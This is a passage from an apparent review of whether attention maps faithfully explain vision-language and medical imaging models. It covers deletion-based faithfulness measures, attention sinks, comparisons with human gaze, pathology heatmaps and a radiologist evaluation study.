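| Either is enough | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

The measure works as intended in the first row, where an explanation scores higher if it identifies the patches and words that the model combines. In the second row, the score is zero no matter how well the explanation identifies the visual evidence.

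The third row shows a more serious weakness. An explanation that correctly identifies both sources of evidence gets −0.45, while one that marks only irrelevant patches and words would get 0, because all four confidences would be 0.50. Ky and colleagues use this situation, in which a model can answer from either the picture or the text, to argue that ordinary deletion tests are unfair to good explanations, but their own measure is also unfair to them. It is best suited to questions that require both the picture and the text, and the researchers did choose three collections designed to limit guessing from the text.

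They also compared how the methods ranked in an image-only test and a text-only test. The rank correlation was −0.06, which they present as a collapse of the usual approach. But a method can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, so the two rankings may differ without either test being wrong. The unchanged confidence in the racket example is the better argument.

On 200 examples, the new measure had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Shapley interaction index, a game-theoretic measure of how much two players achieve together. It took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index. The new measure therefore closely approximates the index, but the comparison doesn't test whether the index captures faithfulness.

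### Attention-based methods on the joint measure

Ky and colleagues scored eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-2B. The last column adjusts for differences between models, collections and individual questions.

| Method | Average score | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.099 | 0.026 |
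| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| GradCAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

LLaVA-CAM and TAM are the two methods designed for vision-language models. Ky and colleagues suspect that both methods act too much like object detectors, marking the object a person would expect whether or not the model combined that object with the question.

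A random ranking gets more than 70 percent of the top score because every ranking eventually includes the whole picture and the whole question as k grows. The advantage over random is therefore more useful than the raw score. On average, the three attention-based methods have a clearly larger advantage than the two specialized ones, but the three differ little from one another. AttnLRP leads rollout by 0.001, and the gradient-weighted version of rollout scored highest on two of the three collections. AttnLRP also differs greatly from a plain attention map, since it traces relevance back from the answer through every part of the network.

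Rollout and TAM rank in opposite order in the two studies. On TextVQA, hiding the region that rollout marked changed 9.5 percent of answers, close to the rate for hiding random cells, while hiding the region that TAM marked changed 33.2 percent. On the joint measure, rollout ranks near the top and TAM near the bottom.

The results may differ partly because the joint measure also depends on how a method ranks the words, which *AnswerMap* did not test. Rollout might have scored high because it ranked the words well, although Achtibat and colleagues found it worse than random at ranking words for a text-only language model. The studies also used different models and questions. Neither result supports a general claim that rollout is faithful or unfaithful.

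Ky and colleagues' objection to image-only tests applies less to the TextVQA result than to the GQA result. A question about the writing on a sign rarely reveals what the sign says, and more than half of the TextVQA answers changed when *AnswerMap* hid the right cells. Common answers about objects are easier to guess in GQA, and no method changed more than 22.4 percent of the answers there.

### Did sinks spoil the attention maps?

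*AnswerMap* attributes attention's poor results to sinks, which is plausible for the deletion test. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-4B where sinks were strongest, Zhang and colleagues counted about five per picture, and these held 73 percent of the attention within the image. If each fell in a different cell, five of the eight deletions would target patches that the model hardly uses.

Sinks can't explain *AnswerMap*'s other main result as easily. In that test, the model pointed to a described object, and the researchers calculated the chance that a map gave the chosen point a higher value than a random point. Attention from the best layer of Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.38, below the 0.50 expected from a random map, while *AnswerMap* scored 0.82. This measure depends only on how the map ranks the points, so five sinks among 500 patches could lower it by only about 0.01. The chosen point must therefore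 have ranked below most of the ordinary patches as well.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' measurements. At the best layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, the patch with the most attention was on the relevant object in 82 percent of their pictures, without any cleaning. The two studies used different variants of the model, different pictures and different instructions, and any of these could contribute to the discrepancy. The result also depends on the model's size. In *AnswerMap*'s test, attention from Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.63.

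Repeating the deletion test on maps with the sinks removed could settle the role of sinks. Zhang and colleagues found that, for Qwen3-VL-8B, their crops missed the object far less often when they cleaned the map first. Before padding, each crop covered a ninth of the picture, close to the eighth that *AnswerMap* hides. Hiding the region marked by a cleaned map should therefore remove the object much more often, and attention's score would probably rise in models with strong sinks.

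Zhang and colleagues also discarded image tokens partway through Qwen3-VL-8B, keeping the half or quarter with the most attention. Accuracy was 73 percent whether they ranked the tokens by the raw map or the cleaned one, so the sinks were evidently dispensable. But this test keeps the marked patches, so it can't show whether the model needed them to answer.

Liu and colleagues' method corrects patches that have more than ten times the weight of their neighbours. This correction works somewhat like sink removal. They attribute these patches to textures or edges that resemble the evidence, but sinks would also have much more weight than their neighbours. Without the correction, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 73.4 to 70.9 percent. The cleaner map helped the model more, but this doesn't prove that the model had relied on the region the map marked.

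Choosing which heads to map may remove part of the problem without any editing. Zhang and colleagues found that some heads attend to sinks and others to objects. Heads that gave most of their image attention to sinks gave the object about a tenth of the attention it would get under an even spread. Heads that gave sinks less than half of their image attention gave the object 10 to 30 times an even share. Averaging over all heads mixes the two kinds, and the sinks can easily dominate the result.

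### Blocking attention while leaving the picture intact

Greying out part of a picture hides that part from every head in every layer, so the test can't show whether the attention in the map carried the information. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which leaves the picture unchanged and stops selected heads from attending to it.

The model answered four-way multiple-choice questions about what a photograph showed. The researchers lowered the selected heads' attention to the photograph by subtracting a number from those heads' scores for all image tokens before softmax, and measured how much the probability of the target answer fell. They then did the same with a photograph that contained none of the four options, and subtracted the second drop from the first to remove the part of the drop unrelated to the picture's content. For example,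 if the probability falls by 0.130 with the original photograph and by 0.005 with the unrelated one, the result is 0.125.

Blocking the selected heads gave a score of 0.125. Blocking heads that mainly attend to sinks, heads that mainly attend to text, whole layers, or random sets of 200 or 400 heads gave scores between −0.001 and 0.025. The effect therefore depended on which heads were blocked, not just how many, which is good evidence that the model used the selected heads' attention to the picture. The other heads could still attend to the picture, so 0.125 probably understates how much the answer depended on it.

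Another version of the test divides the picture into four and hides only one quarter from the selected heads. This comes closer to testing an attention map, because it can show whether those heads' attention to a particular place affected the answer.

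## Do attention maps help the people who read them?

People who read an attention map are usually deciding something, such as whether to accept an answer or which part of a scan to examine. A map can persuade them even when it misrepresents the model's processing, and an accurate map can still be useless for the decision. Researchers have often compared the maps with where people look, which is simpler than testing whether the maps improve decisions.

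### Comparing the maps with human attention

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected the human maps that Zhang, Niebles and Soto later used to judge their networks. They showed people a blurred picture, a question and the correct answer, and had them sharpen only as much of the picture as someone else would need to answer. A second group got 78.7 percent of the questions right from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0 percent for the original pictures, so the marked regions were almost sufficient for human readers.

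Das and colleagues reduced all the maps to a 14 by 14 grid and calculated the rank correlation between human and machine maps.

| Map compared with a human map | All human maps | Human maps away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Predictor of eye movements that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
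| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

The eye-movement predictor matched the human maps nearly twice as well as the networks did, without receiving the question. It did so mostly by favouring the middle of the picture, where the objects people ask about tend to be. A central blob that was the same for every picture had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. So a map with no information about the picture, the question or the network can match the human maps better than a network's attention weights do.

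The last column excludes every human map that correlated positively with the blob. The co-attention network then scores highest, but its score of 0.114 indicates very little agreement, and this selection penalizes any map that favours the centre.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two recent VLMs with eye-tracking records for 4,887 photographs. Ten people had searched the photographs for an object, such as a stop sign, and ten others had viewed them to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and had them list the points they would examine. Zhang also mapped the models' attention weights from the name of the object, or from the word "remember", to the image tokens. The table shows the correlation with the eye-tracking records of people who had the same task.

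| Task | Qwen3-VL, listed points | Qwen3-VL, attention | Gemma-4, listed points | Gemma-4, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Viewing for a memory test | 0.48 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of map matched people doing the same task better than people doing the other task, so the models' attention changes with the goal. But the listed points always matched human gaze better than the attention maps did, even though Zhang had chosen the layers for their resemblance to human gaze on 54 other pictures. For the memory task, Zhang used a single layer because no broad band of layers resembled human gaze. The attention results therefore describe some of the most human-like layers rather than typical layers.

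The listed points are part of the model's answer and don't record where it looked. When the object was absent, Qwen3-VL often concluded that it was absent before listing places where such an object might be. The list can therefore resemble a person's search even when the model didn't search.

Agreement with people measures only a map's plausibility. Zhang mentions a program trained directly on human eye movements that reached correlations of 0.68, 0.54 and 0.59 on the three tasks. Its maps would look more human than Gemma-4's own attention if someone laid them over Gemma-4's answers, even though the program has no connection to Gemma-4.

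### Heatmaps of tissue slides

A plausible map can still be useful if it points a doctor to the right place. Pathologists examine slides of tissue for signs of cancer, and a scanned slide can have billions of pixels. The label usually covers the whole slide, because marking individual regions takes experts a long time.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, designed a network for this kind of data. In multiple instance learning, a program learns from labels for whole collections of items. Here the collection is a slide cut into patches, and the slide is positive if at least one patch is. The network turns each patch into a vector h_k and computes

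$$z=\sum_ka_kh_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{\exp\big(w^{\top}\tanh(Vh_k)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(w^{\top}\tanh(Vh_j)\big)}$$

where V is a learned matrix and w a learned vector. A final component converts z into the probability that the slide is positive. Yang and colleagues had used almost the same calculation for words in a document, with w as a query that never changes. Because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, a second version multiplies it by a sigmoid gate, which lets the weights depend on the patches in more complex ways.

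In this design, each vector comes from a single patch, without the mixing that makes transformer maps hard to read. A heatmap colours each patch by its weight. Ilse and colleagues wrote that high weights in a positive slide should ideally fall on the positive patches, and they regarded the weights as a proxy for patch scores. Training does not enforce this, because the only labels it uses are for whole slides.

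*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to a prediction, because these networks contain nonlinear operations. Suppose the final component outputs "cancer" only if a certain number in z exceeds 1. A patch with a weight of 0.9 raises that number to 0.95, and a patch with a weight of 0.1 adds another 0.1. Both patches are necessary for the prediction, but the heatmap makes the second look almost irrelevant.

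The colours can also exaggerate small differences. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes the common step of rescaling the weights within each slide to run from 0 to 1. Even a healthy slide then has a patch in the hottest colour. If a slide has 10,000 patches with weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011, the rescaled map runs from the coldest colour to the hottest, although the network weighted the patches almost equally.

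*GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that existing attention-based methods for slides fail tests of whether the marked patches are sufficient and whether they are necessary. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, also conclude that attention does not faithfully show how most of these models decide. Both teams propose a replacement, so they have some incentive to find fault with attention, but their findings are consistent with what happened with text classifiers.

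One alternative is xMIL-LRP, which applies relevance propagation to slide networks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that researchers have used it on slides of breast and lung cancer, but that it remains limited to research. The paper recommends reporting the propagation rules, running deletion tests and comparing the maps with regions that experts mark.

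Many papers check only whether the heatmap agrees with a pathologist's judgement. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* presents heatmaps that pathologists reviewed and found consistent with tumour regions, and describes them as qualitative evidence. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) sets a heatmap of a lung cancer slide beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour. These checks are reasonable if the map is meant to show a pathologist where to look first, since a map that highlights the tumour saves time whether or not the network relied on that region. They are not enough for a pathologist who suspects that the network's diagnosis is wrong and wants to know what it was based on.

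### Seven radiologists judge five maps

Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, asked doctors what they thought of such maps. Distal myopathy is a group of genetic muscle diseases that often make affected muscles look unusually bright on MRI scans. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,371 images, of which 584 showed the disease. In cross-validation, it correctly classified 94.8 percent of images from patients it had not been trained on.

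The classifier runs two convolutional networks on the same image, one that captures the overall context and one limited to small details. The title's "multimodal" refers to this pair, not to different kinds of input. At each position, an attention gate uses the vectors from both networks to compute a number between 0 and 1, then multiplies the detail network's vector by that number. The researchers project the gated vectors onto the scan as a heatmap. The final classifier also receives a summary directly from each network, so the heatmap shows only one of the three routes to the diagnosis.

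They first ran the same kind of two-sided deletion test as Achtibat and colleagues, blurring the pixels step by step. The gated maps averaged 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a good map should score well above 0.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues infer that the predictions are robust to losing the marked pixels. That can't be the full explanation, because scores for individual images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7. The maps evidently ranked the pixels well for some images and nearly backwards for others, and a doctor looking at one map couldn't tell which kind it was.

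Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience then took part in the study. All of them had used AI tools for clinical decisions before. They outlined the diseased areas in five images, commented on the maps for the same images, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The study was limited to five images because only those had reference outlines, which a senior radiologist had drawn.

On average, 30 percent of a map's total strength fell inside the reference outline. One image, at 80 percent, accounts for more than half of that average, and the other four ranged from 6 to 33 percent. For the areas that the seven radiologists drew, the share was between 48 and 97 percent.

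A second measure makes the maps look better than they are. It selects the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the reference outline contains, and calculates the share that fall inside the outline. The maps scored 0.39, higher than five of the seven radiologists, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the maps located the most important pixels better. But a hand-drawn area doesn't rank its pixels, so a radiologist who marks only a quarter of the reference area, and nothing outside it, would score about 0.25. One participant scored 0.25 even though 97 percent of the marked area was correct, so the low score probably reflects a cautious outline rather than marking the wrong place.

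The seven radiologists rated the maps poorly. All of them strongly disagreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas, and all disagreed, five strongly, that the maps were accurate enough. Only two agreed that the maps were understandable. In their comments, they mentioned highlights outside the muscles and a lack of the symmetry they expected. Some praised maps for marking the healthier part of a muscle, which shows that readers also have to work out whether a bright area means disease or its absence.

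Five of the seven radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Their criticism of the maps seems justified, but their distrust of the diagnoses may not be, since the classifier was right about 19 times out of 20 in testing. A poor map might lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. The study can't show whether this happened, because it had no comparison group that saw the diagnoses without maps and did not measure whether the maps changed any radiologist's diagnosis.

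### Measuring what readers do with a map

To find out whether maps help, researchers would need to compare people who see only a model's answer with people who also see its map, on cases that include some of the model's mistakes. Comparing accuracy alone could mislead them. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and is right on 90 of 100 scans. Doctors without maps follow its answer 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise choose the other label. They get 74 scans right, 72 by following a correct answer and 2 by rejecting a wrong one.

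Now suppose that impressive maps make the doctors follow the model 90 percent of the time, again regardless of whether it is right. They get 82 scans right, eight more than before, but they also accept nine of the ten wrong answers instead of eight. The maps have not helped them tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers therefore have to count accepted errors separately. They could also show another group maps taken from other scans, to test whether the content of a map matters or only its presence.

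Park and colleagues measured something close to this when they had people guess whether a model was right. But those participants knew the correct answer to each question, whereas a doctor reading a new scan does not.

### How often researchers test the maps they publish

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 publications from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining attention-based models. Most of the models combined several inputs or generated output such as text. Three of the publications present tools for displaying explanations. Among the other 52, the largest category is attention-based explanations, with 18 publications, and another eight combine attention with gradients or other methods.

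Kibria and colleagues counted 81 evaluations of explanations. Some papers used more than one kind.

| Kind of evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| Qualitative judgement, such as whether a map looks sensible | 47 |
| Faithfulness | 18 |
| Overlap with marked regions or words | 5 |
| Simplicity of the explanation | 2 |
| Stability under small changes to the input | 1 |
| Randomization of the model | 0 |
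| Required mathematical properties | 0 |
| Ratings or tasks with human participants | 3 |
| Unclassified | 5 |

The figure of 18 is too high for faithfulness in the usual sense, because it includes papers that scored a model's written explanation by its overlap with a human-written one, which measures plausibility. Kibria and colleagues describe two papers, by Chefer and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that ran deletion tests on each kind of input separately.

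None of the papers used a randomization test, although it is one of the easier tests to run. Researchers replace some or all of a trained model's parameters with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, the map can't reflect much of what the model learned.

None of the three evaluations with human participants measured whether explanations improved people's decisions. In one, crowd workers judged model-written summaries. In another, five people rated a dialogue system's answers. Only the third evaluated explanations, which novices rated from 1 to 5.

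The review's coverage ends before most of the tests on current VLMs, so it may underestimate how much testing researchers do now. But it mainly searched for titles with words such as "explain" or "interpret", and papers that only include a heatmap among their results may well test that heatmap less.

Some of the papers left out information that readers need to interpret the attention maps. Kibria and colleagues note that two studies, one of depression and one of drug targets, displayed attention weights without specifying how they had combined the heads. A study that assigned diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries highlighted the "top attention scores" without explaining how it calculated them, and it did not evaluate its explanations.
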